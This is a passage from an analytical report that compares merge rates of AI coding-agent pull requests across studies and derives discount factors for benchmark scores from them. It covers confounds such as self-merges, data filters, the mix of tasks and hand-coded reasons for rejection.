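Even among popular projects, a few can dominate an agent's merge rate. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues fitted a statistical model that estimates how often each agent's pull requests would be merged in a typical repository, allowing for some repositories merging more than others. Codex's rate falls from 90.0% in the raw counts to 73.5% in the model. Claude Code's rises from 75.8% to 84.3%, although the difference between the two agents could be due to chance. Codex's rate probably drops because many of its pull requests went to repositories that merge nearly everything. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* reports that only 8.3% of repositories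 in the AIDev subset above 100 stars received pull requests from more than one of the five agents, so comparing agents largely means comparing different sets of maintainers.

The pull requests also differ in size and in how often they are linked to an issue. In the sample from Popescu and colleagues, the median human pull request changed about 60 lines and the median Claude Code one changed 376. Codex's were smaller than the other agents'. About half of Copilot's pull requests were linked to an issue, compared with 8% of human ones, and Codex's rarely were. Copilot's pull requests therefore start most like SWE-bench Verified tasks, but their merge rates are among the lowest.

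### Dates and filters

Between the first two AIDev releases, Codex's merge rate rose from 65.3% to 82.6%. Both rates are shares of all opened pull requests, so a different denominator doesn't explain the rise. Late merges explain at most part of it, because 13.4% of Codex's pull requests were still open in the first release, and merging all of them would have brought the rate only to 78.7%. The rest of the increase must come from repositories with between 100 and 500 stars, or from pull requests opened after 22 June. The published rates don't separate these two causes. Copilot's smaller rise, from 38.2% to 43.0%, could be entirely due to late merges.

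Trends in merge rates differ by agent. Pinna and colleagues found that Devin's acceptance rate rose by about 0.8 points a week over 32 weeks, from roughly 60% to 80%, while the other agents' rates stayed fairly level. They could not tell whether Devin or its users had improved. Restricting the data to the eleven weeks that all five agents had in common raised Devin's rate from 61.6% to 68.0%, so it no longer trailed Copilot. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, whose data run four months longer, found that rates rose for Claude Code and Copilot, fell for Codex and Cursor, and showed no consistent trend for Devin. They found no strong evidence that merge rates improve as agents mature.

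Pooled merge rates don't help answer this question because they depend on the mix of agents. Across all agents, people merged 71.5% of the pull requests in the AIDev subset that Ehsani and colleagues used, and 67.6% of those in the later copy used in *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data*. Between the two, the rates for Codex, Copilot, Claude Code and Devin all rose, and only Cursor's fell. The pooled rate dropped mainly because Codex's share of the pull requests shrank from 65% to 50% and Copilot's more than doubled.

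None of these rates is specific to the models of 2026. The AIDev studies and the two other academic datasets end in 2025, and LogicStar's dashboard combines all its data since May 2025 into one running total per agent. Anyone who applies the resulting discount to a new benchmark score must assume that the relationship between scores and merges has not changed for at least a year.

Filters can affect merge rates as much as dates do. Pinna and colleagues started from the same 33,596 pull requests as Ehsani and colleagues, but they report a rate of 68.0% for Copilot instead of 43.0%, and 77.9% for Codex instead of 82.6%. This reduces the gap between the two agents from 40 points to 10. Pinna and colleagues left out open pull requests, which raises both rates, and required a review or comment from another person, which affects each agent differently. Only 9% of Codex's pull requests remained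 after filtering, compared with 44% of Copilot's. The filters evidently removed many Codex changes that developers had merged without comment, while for Copilot they removed open drafts and attempts that somebody closed without discussion.

The filtered rates are closer to what a forecaster wants because at least one other account responded to each pull request. But people may comment on the changes they already think are worth saving. If so, the filter selects for quality as well as scrutiny, and Copilot's 68.0% is too high an estimate for all its pull requests.

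### The discounts these rates imply

Dividing each merge rate by a benchmark score of 70%, roughly what the best systems had reached when the first AIDev paper appeared, gives the naive discount. Copilot's 38.2% in that paper produces a factor of 0.55, and Devin's 37.8% in the Python repositories gives almost the same. At the other end, Codex's 93.4% on the dashboard gives 1.33. Dividing first by the human rate there, to allow for the human work that maintainers also reject, raises it further:

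(93.4 / 80.3) / 0.70 = 1.66.

With this factor, an agent that scores 70% on the benchmark would produce usable code in 116% of its attempts.

Choosing a single agent does not narrow the range much. Claude Code's factor is 0.75 in the first AIDev release and 1.55 on the dashboard after the human adjustment. For Copilot in the first AIDev release alone, the factor is 0.55 as a share of all opened pull requests and 0.78 as a share of closed ones, or 0.71 and 0.94 after dividing by the matching human rates. All four factors come from the same 1,462 Copilot pull requests. For a later model that scores 90%, multiplying by these factors gives estimates of usable code from 49% to 85%.

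## Comparisons within the same authors, repositories and tasks

In AIDev's popular repositories, people merged 76.8% of closed agent PRs and 82.8% of closed human ones, according to *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026). The six-point gap could come from the code, but the two groups also differ in author, repository and type of task. Several studies hold some of these constant. Their samples are much smaller than those in the large counts, but they are more useful for estimating how much to discount benchmark scores because they leave fewer other explanations for a gap.

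### The same developers with and without Claude Code

Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, compared pull requests (PRs) that the same developers wrote with and without Claude Code. They searched repositories with at least 10 stars for PRs whose descriptions contained "Generated with Claude Code", from the agent's release on 24 February 2025 to 30 April 2025. After dropping 54 that were still open, they had 743. For each author and repository, they then sampled an equal number of PRs that the same person had written without the agent. They excluded 176 agent PRs for which they could not find enough matches, leaving 567 agent PRs and 567 human ones in 157 projects. Both groups therefore have the same authors, with the same reputations, and the same maintainers.

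Maintainers merged 83.8% of the agent PRs and 91.0% of the human ones. The difference is statistically significant, but it shrinks when the comparison is limited to PRs from the same period. Many authors had not written enough pull requests by hand in those two months, so Watanabe and colleagues included human PRs from as far back as April 2024. Only 238 of the human PRs date from the same period as the agent PRs, and maintainers merged 87.0% of those. Watanabe and colleagues consider this close enough to 91.0% to show that the longer period did not bias their results. But using only those 238 PRs cuts the gap from 7.2 points to 3.2, which chance alone could produce in samples of this size. Claude Code's merge rate is 92% of the human rate in the full comparison and 96% in the same-period one.

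The two groups also needed similar amounts of revision. Among merged pull requests, 54.9% of Claude Code's and 58.5% of the human ones had a single commit, which Watanabe and colleagues count as no revision. The difference is not statistically significant. Counting commits is a rough measure of revision, since a developer can make several before anyone sees the work. Single-commit merges make up 46% of all the agent's closed pull requests and 53% of the human ones. When there were later commits, the median was two in both groups.

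Watanabe and colleagues read the later commits in all 214 revised agent PRs. Of these PRs, 47.7% had bug fixes, 29.0% had documentation changes, 27.1% had refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) and 23.4% had style corrections. In one case, the agent's code only gave a warning when a file operation failed, and a later commit made it stop with an error. They did not classify the revisions to the human PRs in the same way, so these figures don't show that Claude Code's work had more bugs than the human work. Claude co-authored 34.1% of the revision commits, so people did not make all the repairs by hand.

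The rejections say little about code quality. Maintainers closed 92 of the agent PRs, and in 64.1% of those cases nobody left an explanation.

The tasks also differed. In a sample of merged pull requests, about 31% of both the agent and human PRs fixed bugs, but 18.8% of the agent PRs worked on tests, compared with 4.5% of the human ones. Refactoring and documentation were also more common among the agent PRs. The agent PRs added a median of 48 lines, twice the human median, and 40% of them had more than one purpose, compared with 12% of the human PRs.

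### Merge rates by type of task

Task type has a large effect on merge rates. Among the 7,156 filtered pull requests that Pinna and colleagues studied, people merged 82.1% of documentation changes, 66.1% of new features, 66.0% of bug fixes and 55.4% of performance improvements. Documentation may be easier to write well, or reviewers may be less strict about it.

AIDev's subset of repositories with more than 100 stars contains 33,596 agent pull requests, which Ehsani and colleagues broke down by agent and task. The table shows the percentage of all opened pull requests that were merged, with a dash where an agent had fewer than ten.

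| Task | Codex | Copilot | Claude Code | Cursor | Devin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 92 | 61 | 75 | 74 | 71 |
| New features | 81 | 38 | 57 | 60 | 54 |
| Bug fixes | 82 | 42 | 57 | 68 | 43 |
| Refactoring | 80 | 48 | 50 | 65 | 57 |
| Tests | 84 | 37 | – | 62 | 50 |
| Performance | 68 | 27 | – | 46 | 35 |
| All tasks | 83 | 43 | 59 | 65 | 54 |

Every agent in the table did better on documentation than on new features, but differences in task mix explain almost none of the 40-point gap between Codex and Copilot. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) lists the number of pull requests behind each rate, so the rates can be reweighted. If Codex had worked on Copilot's mix of tasks but kept its own merge rate for each type of task, its overall rate would still be 83%, and Copilot's would still be 43% with Codex's mix.

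Restricting the data to bug fixes, the kind of work in SWE-bench Verified, mainly affects Devin, whose merge rate falls from 54% to 43%. This lowers its discount factor at a benchmark score of 70% from 0.77 to 0.61. For each of the other four agents, the merge rate for bug fixes is within three percentage points of the overall rate.

Pinna and colleagues also tested whether agents differed on the same type of task. After correcting for the number of tests, they found significant differences in only 6 of 64 comparisons, five of them on bug fixes. Some of the other 58 comparisons included too few pull requests to detect anything but a large difference. On bug fixes, people merged 83.0% of Codex's pull requests, 80.4% of Cursor's and 45.6% of Devin's. Pinna and colleagues did not control for the repository, so these gaps could reflect where the agents were used as well as how good they were.

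### Who submits the work and who merges it

Yoshioka and colleagues collected 64 features of 33,596 agent PRs and 6,618 human PRs, including the size of the change, the description, the amount of discussion and facts about the submitter. They fitted logistic regressions, statistical models that estimate how each feature is related to the odds of a merge. To measure the importance of a group of features, they removed it and checked how much worse the model fitted the data. The submitter's attributes accounted for 69% of the explanatory power for human PRs and 76% for agent PRs. Review and discussion came second, with 7% for human PRs and 5% for agent PRs.

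Most of this seems to come from whether the same account submitted and merged the pull request. Such self-merges make up 77.5% of merged agent PRs and 57.6% of merged human ones. In the models, a self-merge multiplies the odds of merging by about 219 for human PRs and 5,419 for agent PRs.

Odds are the number of merged pull requests for each unmerged one, so a merge rate of 50% means odds of 1 and a rate of 90% means odds of 9. An odds ratio in the thousands is a sign that a feature almost determines the outcome. There are 24,014 merged agent PRs in this dataset, and about 18,600 of them are self-merges. For the raw counts to give a ratio of 5,419, only about six of the 9,582 unmerged pull requests could have the same account in both roles. (The models adjust for other features, so the actual number may be different.)

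Self-merging almost determines the outcome because GitHub records a self-merge only when a developer likes the agent's change enough to merge it. The feature therefore largely restates the outcome, and its odds ratio can't show how often the same code would be merged if somebody else had to decide. Estimating that would require information from before the decision, such as whether the submitter already had permission to merge.

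The models for individual agents fit this explanation. On a scale of predictive accuracy where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model for Codex scores 0.997 and the model for Copilot scores 0.775. Codex users open and merge pull requests under their own accounts, while Copilot opens them under its own account, so the person who merges always has a different one. The size of the change and its commits matter most in Copilot's model. Since Codex opened 65% of the agent pull requests, the result for all agents mostly reflects how people use Codex.

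*Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) linked 9,427 closed pull requests from Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code to the developers who had used the agents. In 93% of the merged ones, the person who gave the agent the task also merged the result. Counting self-merges by account misses this for Copilot, because it opens pull requests from a different account than the developer's.

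This may explain why a developer's role in a project made so little difference to the merge rate. Cynthia and colleagues scored developers by how many of a repository's pull requests they had written or reviewed, and classed roughly the top fifth as core developers. The merge rate was 72.8% for core developers and 72.3% for occasional ones. But occasional developers merged 19.1% of their accepted agent PRs without running any CI checks, compared with 11.2% for core developers. Core developers also edited the agent's work more often (28.3% against 23.5%), and more of their accepted agent PRs went into the project's main branch (85.8% against 77.8%). Two groups can therefore have similar merge rates but different standards for what counts as usable.

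Git, the system that stores a project's history, records an author and a committer for each change. Yu and colleagues used these roles as another measure of human involvement. The merge rate was about 48% when an agent filled both roles, 64% when an agent was the author and a person the committer, and 82% when a person was named for both. When they compared pull requests from the same agent or with similar numbers of commits, the rate was still 25 to 49 percentage points higher with people in both roles than with agents in both. Human help may have improved the code, but developers who put their own names on an agent's commits are probably also more likely to have permission to merge them. The comparison can't separate these two explanations.

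### A repository's history with agents

In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues controlled for the task more tightly by studying only performance fixes, which make software run faster or use fewer resources. They started with 71,677 agent PRs from AIDev. A text filter reduced these to 7,660, and language models narrowed them to 1,613. The researchers then read those and confirmed 1,262 fixes by six agents in 582 repositories. Of the 1,105 that were no longer open, 57% had been merged.

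The agents' merge rates still differed widely, from 73% for Codex, Claude Code and Jules to 30% for Devin, with Copilot at 50%. Merge rates varied even more with the repository's history. People merged 33% of the performance fixes in repositories where they had merged at most 40% of earlier agent pull requests, and 84% where they had merged over 90%. Qi and colleagues measured this history using only decisions made before each fix was opened, so the fix's own outcome could not affect it. The merge rate was also higher in repositories with more experience of the particular agent, at 70% in those that had merged at least 20 of its pull requests, compared with 37% in those that had never received one.

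The content of the fixes explained much less. Merged and rejected fixes addressed similar kinds of inefficiency, and including tests or a speed-up measurement had no detectable effect on whether a fix was merged once other factors were held constant. Repositories with more stars merged fixes less often, but this effect disappeared when the model included the repository's earlier merge rate. Popularity may therefore be a stand-in for how a project treats agents, which would weaken the case for using a star threshold to find strict reviewers.

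These results could mean that maintainers decide on trust or habit and pay little attention to the code, but a repository's history also contains information about quality. If a project's tasks suit agents, or its developers write good instructions, both its earlier and later agent PRs will be better. Qi and colleagues note that, for agents that work under their user's account, the history partly measures that user's own merging habits.

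Evidence suggests that the code itself also matters. Merged fixes tended to replace existing lines, while rejected ones tended to add new mechanisms such as caches. Deleted lines made up 26% of the changed lines in merged fixes and 15% in rejected ones, and the difference persisted within agents and within repositories. Qi and colleagues then showed a language model 40 pairs of fixes, each with one merged and one rejected fix from the same repository and agent, and asked which it would merge. Without seeing the outcomes, the model chose the merged fix in 33 pairs. It may have seen some of these pull requests in training, and reviewers may already have improved the merged fixes. Still, the result suggests that maintainers respond to qualities that the researchers' categories missed.

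Qi and colleagues found a strong link between deleted lines and merging in repositories that had merged between 40% and 90% of earlier agent PRs. They could not detect the link in repositories that had merged less than 40%, and their estimate was unstable in those that had merged more than 90%. Merge rates may therefore be more informative about code in projects that decide case by case than in projects that accept or refuse nearly every PR. A repository's own merge rate can also change. Yu and colleagues followed 233 repositories that adopted a second agent and estimated that their merge rates fell by 12 percentage points afterwards, although the second agent may have worked on different tasks.

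### Approval in five repositories

Qi and colleagues also compared agents with people in the same projects, this time across every kind of task. They collected pull requests opened from January to June 2025 in five repositories where both were active: airbyte, cal.com, crewAI, liam and onlook. After removing PRs from other bots and human PRs with signs of AI help, they had 1,059 agent PRs, almost all from Devin, and 953 human PRs.

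| Step | Agent PRs (%) | Human PRs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Another account reviewed or commented | 89 | 95 |
| Another account approved | 35 | 53 |
| Merged, among those approved | 95 | 96 |
| Merged, among those not approved | 12 | 61 |
| Merged overall | 41 | 80 |

Once somebody had approved a pull request, it was equally likely to be merged whether an agent or a person had written it. This doesn't show that their code was equally good, because approving a pull request is already most of the decision to merge it. The largest difference is among pull requests that nobody other than the author approved. People merged 61% of the unapproved human ones, and authors did 88% of those merges themselves. Devin's account couldn't merge its own pull requests. If unapproved human pull requests had been merged as rarely as unapproved agent ones, the overall human merge rate would have been about 57% instead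 of 80%, closing 23 points of the 39-point gap. Raising the agents' unapproved rate to the human level instead would close 32 points. Either way, most of the gap comes from unapproved pull requests, and the rest from the lower approval rate for agents.

Airbyte is an extreme case. Only 17 of its 162 human PRs had approval from an account other than the author's, but 152 were merged. Of the 145 without approval, 136 were merged by their own authors. Agent PRs were approved much more often, 72 out of 169, but only 42% were merged, compared with 94% of human PRs.

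If we count only merges by someone other than the author, the rates are 39% for agents and 35% for people. But when the author is a bot, the person who merges may be the developer who gave it the task, as the results from Cynthia and colleagues suggest, so these rates don't show that independent reviewers treat agents and people equally.

In crewAI, a framework for building AI agents, the difference arose at approval. Other accounts approved 205 of its 284 human PRs but only 31 of its 283 agent PRs. For example, Devin opened a PR to delete two lines that, according to its description, duplicated tool results in the text sent to a language model. Within two minutes, a maintainer's account posted a review written by AI agents. Nobody approved the PR, and Devin closed it for inactivity after eight days. Four weeks later, a developer opened a PR to delete the same two lines. Another contributor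 approved it in seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes after that.

In a merge rate, the first attempt counts as a failure and the second as a success, although both made the same deletion. The comparison does not isolate bias against agents, because the developers may have discussed the problem between the two attempts, or the second author may have asked a colleague to look. Devin's pull request may also have lacked a person who wanted it merged. Two other performance fixes by agents in the same repository also stalled under a bot account before people merged the same deletion from a human author.

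The 89% in the table overstates human attention because it includes AI-written reviews. In crewAI, an AI-written review comment was the only response from another account on 162 of the 283 agent PRs.

### What matching cannot remove

Even when comparisons are within the same developer and repository, the developer chooses which work to give the agent. A developer might delegate routine jobs and keep the difficult ones, which would raise the agent's merge rate relative to the developer's own. Or the developer might use the agent for experiments that wouldn't otherwise be worth the time, which would lower it. As noted earlier, labels such as "bug fix" are too broad to correct for these differences.

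Watanabe and colleagues point out that the human group may include pull requests written with undisclosed AI help, which would make the two groups look more alike. The large counts have the same problem. This might partly explain why the human merge rate in their study was about 94% for older pull requests and 87.0% for those from early 2025, when more developers had access to agents. But the older ones also came disproportionately from authors who opened few pull requests, so the drop could have other causes.

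*VeeReview* (2026) took the opposite approach and excluded anyone who had used an agent in the same repository. This makes hidden AI help less likely, but it compares different people, with different reputations and permissions. It also discards much of the data. Of 3,760 agent PRs sampled from AIDev, 2,194 had no suitable human PR in the same repository within 90 days. Only 1,464 pairs remained, and the two changes were in the same size band in only 814 of them. Matched results therefore describe projects where people and agents both contribute, which may not be typical of agents' work.

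Matching by repository can also leave differences in timing. In one matched sample in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, the median agent pull request had 50 days to be resolved before the data ended, and the median human pull request had 36. Comparing all opened pull requests would then count more human ones as unmerged simply because they were newer.

The largest remaining problem is screening, because matching authors and repositories does not account for the attempts that developers discarded before opening a pull request. Claude Code's merge rate relative to the same authors' own work was 0.92, and dividing this by a benchmark score of 70% gives a discount factor of 1.32. Using only single-commit merges gives 1.23. Both factors are above 1, so neither can be a conditional merge rate.

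## Reasons for rejection, coded by hand

In a merge rate, every pull request closed without merging counts as a failure, even if the maintainer closed it because a colleague had already fixed the same bug. Forecasters could better estimate the share of attempts that produce acceptable code if they could exclude closures that weren't the agent's fault. Several teams have tried to identify those closures by reading closed pull requests one by one.

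### How the coding works

The researchers draw a random sample of PRs that were closed without being merged. They read each PR's comments and, in most studies, its CI results and commit history, then assign it a main cause of rejection. Some use an earlier study's list of causes, while others build a list as they read. Two people usually label the same PRs separately and compare their labels.

The percentage of matching labels overstates how well coders agree. If two coders each put a random 70% of closures under "no reason given", they would agree on that label in about half of all cases by luck. The usual measure, Cohen's kappa, allows for this:

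kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means the coders agree no more often than by chance, and 1 means they always agree. Ehsani and colleagues sampled 600 rejected agent PRs and had a kappa of 0.55 on the first 50. They discussed their disagreements, revised the categories, labelled 50 more and reached 0.91 across all 100. That figure may overstate agreement on the rest of the sample, because it includes the 50 PRs they had already discussed. Each coder then labelled another 250 PRs alone.

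Coders can also agree on a label that is wrong. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) used two language models to label why 38,262 PRs that changed infrastructure code, the files that configure servers and cloud services, were closed. The models agreed on 93% of them. One of the researchers then labelled a sample without seeing the models' answers. The comparison showed that both models had marked most of the maintainers' explicit rejections as "unclear", along with most of the PRs that nobody had meant to merge. Correcting for these errors raised the estimated share of closed PRs written by humans that nobody had meant to merge from 5.3% to 28.7%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

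### Closures without a reason

By the time Ehsani and colleagues read their 600 PRs, 38 were no longer accessible. They sorted the other 562 by reason for rejection, but calculated percentages from the original 600. The largest group, 228 PRs (38%), had no meaningful human review before closure. Another 142 (24%) duplicated work in other PRs, 99 (17%) failed CI or tests, and 34 (6%) had incorrect or incomplete code. Maintainers turned down 24 because they did not want the feature. The remaining 35 were rejected for rarer reasons, such as the agent ignoring reviewers' instructions, a missing licence agreement, or the PR having been opened only as a test.

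Some of the duplicates may have contained usable code. In one example, a maintainer closed an agent PR because a larger PR included its changes. The agent's work may then have entered the project, although its PR counts as a rejection.

Human PRs are also often closed without an explanation. In *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026), Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues read 109 rejected PRs from each of five agents and 109 from people, all in repositories with at least 100 stars. They found no explanation for 69.0% of the agent PRs and 62.4% of the human ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The unexplained share was about 50% for Devin and Claude Code and over 80% for Codex, Copilot and Cursor. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports an unexplained share of 38.8% across all agents and 56.2% for Codex.

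Nakashima and colleagues list seven reasons for rejection that appeared only among agent PRs, including excessive size and distrust of AI-written code. This is weak evidence that reviewers reject agent PRs for different reasons than human ones. The sample had five times as many agent PRs as human PRs, so a rare reason was more likely to turn up among the agent PRs. Only eight agent PRs were closed for their size, and one for distrust. If human PRs were closed for their size at the same rate, a sample of 109 human PRs would still contain no such case about one time in five. One of the seven reasons is also a category for comments that the coders could not interpret.

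Inactivity was the reason for 32.1% of rejected Devin PRs, compared with 2.8% of rejected human PRs. Devin can close its own PRs automatically, and in one case it did so after a week without activity. We can't tell from such a closure whether anyone had read the code and disliked it.

People may close PRs without explanation because nobody else is involved. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the PR's author was the only human in the discussion for 40.1% of agent PRs, compared with 21.5% of human ones. A developer who tries an agent, dislikes the result and closes the PR has little reason to write down why.

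Maintainers sometimes stay silent with strangers as well. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) collected 1,786 PRs that projects had flagged as "slop", meaning low-value generated work. The largest group, 439 PRs, had no stated reason, and about three quarters of those were in two projects. Raskin and colleagues suspect fatigue, but note that projects may also have a policy of not replying, or discuss such PRs in private. In another 117 cases, the maintainer said only that the work looked AI-generated. The code in these PRs may have been bad, but the record doesn't show it. The sample contains only PRs already labelled as slop, so these proportions don't apply to agent PRs in general.

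### Why two studies of bug fixes disagree

Bug fixes are the closest match to SWE-bench Verified, and two teams have studied rejected ones from almost the same pool. AIDev's subset of repositories with more than 100 stars contains 2,113 fixes by five agents that people closed without merging. Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026) sampled 326 of these in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* covers 306 of the 1,497 that remain after excluding Codex. The table compares the two studies' results with those of the broader studies, as percentages of the rejected PRs in each sample. A dash means the study had no separate category.

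| Study | No review or no reason | Another change replaced it | Inactivity | Failed tests, builds or deployment | Incorrect or incomplete code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ehsani and colleagues: all tasks | 38 | 24 | – | 17 | 6 |
| Nakashima and colleagues: all tasks, agents | 69 | 9 | 8 | – | 1 |
| Nakashima and colleagues: all tasks, people | 62 | 16 | 3 | – | 1 |
| Alam and colleagues: bug fixes | 9 | 22 | 9 | 23 | 15 |
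| *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* | 49 | 6 | 17 | 7 | 6 |

The mix of agents explains part of the gap between the two bug-fix studies. Codex accounts for 50 of the 59 test failures that Alam and colleagues found. Without Codex, test failures would make up about 4% of their sample instead of 18%. This is approximate because some of the numbers in their breakdown by agent don't add up. Their sample also includes only 50 fixes by Devin, about half as many as a random draw should have produced, which would lower the share closed for inactivity.

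Alam and colleagues could not find a clear reason for 9% of closures, compared with 49% in the other study. Leaving out Codex does not explain the difference, because by the same breakdown the figure for Alam and colleagues would still be about 10%. The coders probably differed in how far they searched and how much they were willing to infer. Alam and colleagues followed links to other issues and PRs to check whether a different merged change had solved the problem. Agreement between their coders (kappa) was 0.82, compared with 0.605 in the other study, where a third researcher had to settle 93 of the 306 cases.

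The categories also overlap. If a maintainer fixes a bug in a different way and closes the agent's PR, Alam and colleagues could classify the issue as resolved by another PR, which they treat as a matter of priority. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* could classify the same case as "wrong approach", a category that includes bugs resolved through an alternative implementation, and treats it as a fault in the agent's work. A PR that fails a test and then closes automatically after a week without activity could count as a test failure or as inactivity.

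Another 8.5% of the closures in that study happened because the agent broke down or reached a usage limit. In one case, a developer gave up because Devin had become unreachable. These attempts are weak evidence of the quality of the agent's code, but a benchmark would score them as failures.

### Agent failures, workflow closures and human repairs

Peralta and colleagues used broader categories, which are easier to turn into a discount on benchmark scores. They coded 353 rejected PRs and 364 merged ones from repositories with at least 500 stars, and two people read each PR. They counted a rejection as an agent failure if checks or tests failed, or if a reviewer said the change did not work. They counted duplicates, replaced changes, inactivity, test submissions and PRs sent to the wrong place as workflow closures, and labeled ambiguous cases "unknown". They found 126 agent failures (35.7%),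 110 workflow closures (31.2%) and 117 unknown cases (33.1%), with a kappa of about 0.90 for agreement between readers.

People visibly helped on 15.4% of the merged PRs, usually with missing tests, CI settings or project conventions, and rarely with the main function of the code. For 20 merged PRs (5.5%), the coders could not tell whether anyone had helped.

Agent failures made up 48% of Codex's rejections but only 24% of Devin's, while workflow closures made up 17% of Codex's and 45% of Devin's. Reviewers had visibly helped with 29 of Copilot's 49 merged PRs and 25 of Devin's 107, but with only one of Codex's 167 and one of Cursor's 33. The sample has eight rejected and eight merged PRs from Claude Code, too few to draw any conclusion about it.

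An account by a Microsoft engineer shows why it can make sense to separate workflow closures from failures. It covers 878 Copilot PRs in dotnet/runtime, the repository behind the company's .NET programming platform, up to March 2026. Maintainers had merged 535 and closed 253 without merging them, and 56 of the closed ones contained no changes. In some of these, the developer had changed their mind before Copilot began coding, and in others the issue was already fixed. Excluding all 56 raises the merge rate among PRs that were merged or closed from 67.9% to 73.1%.

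In another case, an issue asked for the software to reject certain text-search patterns as invalid. Copilot made the change cleanly but had to alter existing tests, and from those tests the engineer realised that the current behaviour was deliberate. The engineer closed both the PR and the issue. SWE-bench Verified has no tasks like this, because every issue in it was resolved by a merged human fix. A third PR looks more like a failure of the agent. It went through more than 20 commits, and Copilot needed several rounds of feedback before it split the code into separate files for each platform. The change also made compiled programs larger, which needed further investigation, and the PR was closed without being merged.

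Workflow closures can't all be counted as harmless, though. Devin accounts for 69 of the 110 that Peralta and colleagues found, and some were probably closed automatically after a period of inactivity. Reviewers may have ignored those PRs because the code was poor. Conversely, some rejections coded as agent failures may not be the agent's fault, since CI checks can fail because of problems with a project's infrastructure.

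### What "human-reviewed" means in this sample

Peralta and colleagues started with 11,048 closed PRs and removed 1,249 that only bots had reviewed. They drew their sample from the remaining 9,799, which they describe as human-reviewed. They define bot-only PRs as those without any human comments, but removing every such PR should have cut the dataset much further. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined all 33,596 agent PRs in AIDev's subset of repositories with at least 100 stars. They found that 61.4% had no recorded review and 22.7% were reviewed only by AI, which leaves 16% reviewed by a person.

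The two datasets are not identical, and a person can comment on a PR without leaving a formal review. Still, the filter removed only 11% of the PRs, and a third of the rejections that Peralta and colleagues then read had no comments or CI failures. The filter apparently dropped PRs where only a bot had commented and kept those with no comments.

The filter barely changes the overall merge rate, from 61% to 63%. But the 63% is for closed PRs in popular repositories in general, many of which may never have had an independent human review.

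### From rejection reasons to a discount

Of the 9,799 PRs, 6,179 were merged and 3,620 were rejected. The hand-coded sample has roughly the same mix of agents, so its percentages can be applied to these totals. Three ways of counting give very different success rates.

Counting only agent failures as failures, and leaving workflow and unexplained closures out of the calculation, gives

6,179 / (6,179 + 0.357 × 3,620) = 83%.

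This assumes that the code in the excluded PRs was as good, on average, as the code in the rest. If every excluded PR had contained acceptable code, the success rate would be 87%, so this is not a strict upper limit.

Counting unexplained closures as failures too gives

6,179 / (6,179 + 0.688 × 3,620) = 71%.

This calculation assumes that every PR closed without explanation was rejected because of its code. It still excludes PRs closed for workflow reasons.

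Counting only merges without visible human help as successes, out of all 9,799 PRs, gives

(1 − 0.154) × 6,179 / 9,799 = 53%.

This figure counts every closure as a failure, even when the PR was a duplicate, and counts every PR that had human help as unacceptable when first submitted. It also counts the 20 merges with unclear histories as having had no help. If all 20 had help, the figure falls to 50%.

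The sampling error on the 83% is only about two points in either direction, so almost all of the 30-point range comes from the choice of what to count. If we use the shares from Ehsani and colleagues instead of those from Peralta and colleagues, and count code and agent problems as failures, the 83% becomes 87% and the 71% becomes 72%.

The same calculations for individual agents give these success rates, in per cent:

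| Agent | Merged, of all closed | Only agent failures count against it | Unexplained closures count too | Merged without visible help, of all closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 71 | 84 | 75 | 71 |
| Cursor | 71 | 79 | 72 | 69 |
| Copilot | 59 | 81 | 67 | 24 |
| Devin | 54 | 83 | 68 | 41 |

The agents are within five points of one another if only clear agent failures count as failures, but up to 47 points apart if merges with human help don't count as successes. The samples for Copilot and Cursor are small, but the difference in the last column is far too large to be due to chance. Codex's users could ask for revisions before opening a PR, while much of the repair work on Copilot's PRs happened in public, so the difference doesn't show that Codex wrote better code.

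At a benchmark score of 70%, the three overall rates give discount factors of 1.18, 1.02 and 0.76. For a later model that scores 90%, these factors predict usable code in 106%, 92% and 69% of attempts. A forecaster could therefore use the same PRs to argue for raising the benchmark score, leaving it almost unchanged or cutting it by about a quarter.

None of the three ways of counting matches the benchmark very well. An agent on SWE-bench Verified gets no help from a reviewer, and nobody closes its patch as a duplicate. The nearest equivalent would count only unaided merges as successes and leave workflow closures out of the total. The success rate is then 70% if unexplained closures are also left out, or 60% if they count as failures. The corresponding discount factors are 1.00 and 0.86. This range is narrower, but users discarding bad attempts before opening a PR still affects it.

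These factors also lack a human baseline, because Peralta and colleagues did not code human PRs in the same way. Barrak and colleagues' results suggest that this matters. In their infrastructure data, human PRs had a merge rate of 78.9%. If 28.7% of the closed ones were never meant to be merged, leaving those out would raise the human rate to about 84%. The same correction would hardly change the agents' rates, since at most 3.4% of their closed PRs were never meant to be merged. Correcting only the agents' rates would therefore make agents look better relative to people than they are.

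## Reviewer effort, as far as GitHub records show it

A merge rate counts every merge equally, whether it took a maintainer two minutes or two hours. A merge that took two hours should count for much less in a forecast, because the maintainer could have spent that time on other work. Peralta and colleagues counted the visible help from reviewers, which is only part of the effort. When a maintainer reads a change for an hour and approves it without comment, GitHub records only the approval.

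### Traces that stand in for effort

Researchers estimate reviewer effort from the time between opening and merge, the number of comments and reviewers, formal requests for changes, and commits that follow feedback. None of these measures how long reviewers worked, but Li and colleagues propose several of them as signals of how much effort it takes people to review agents' work.

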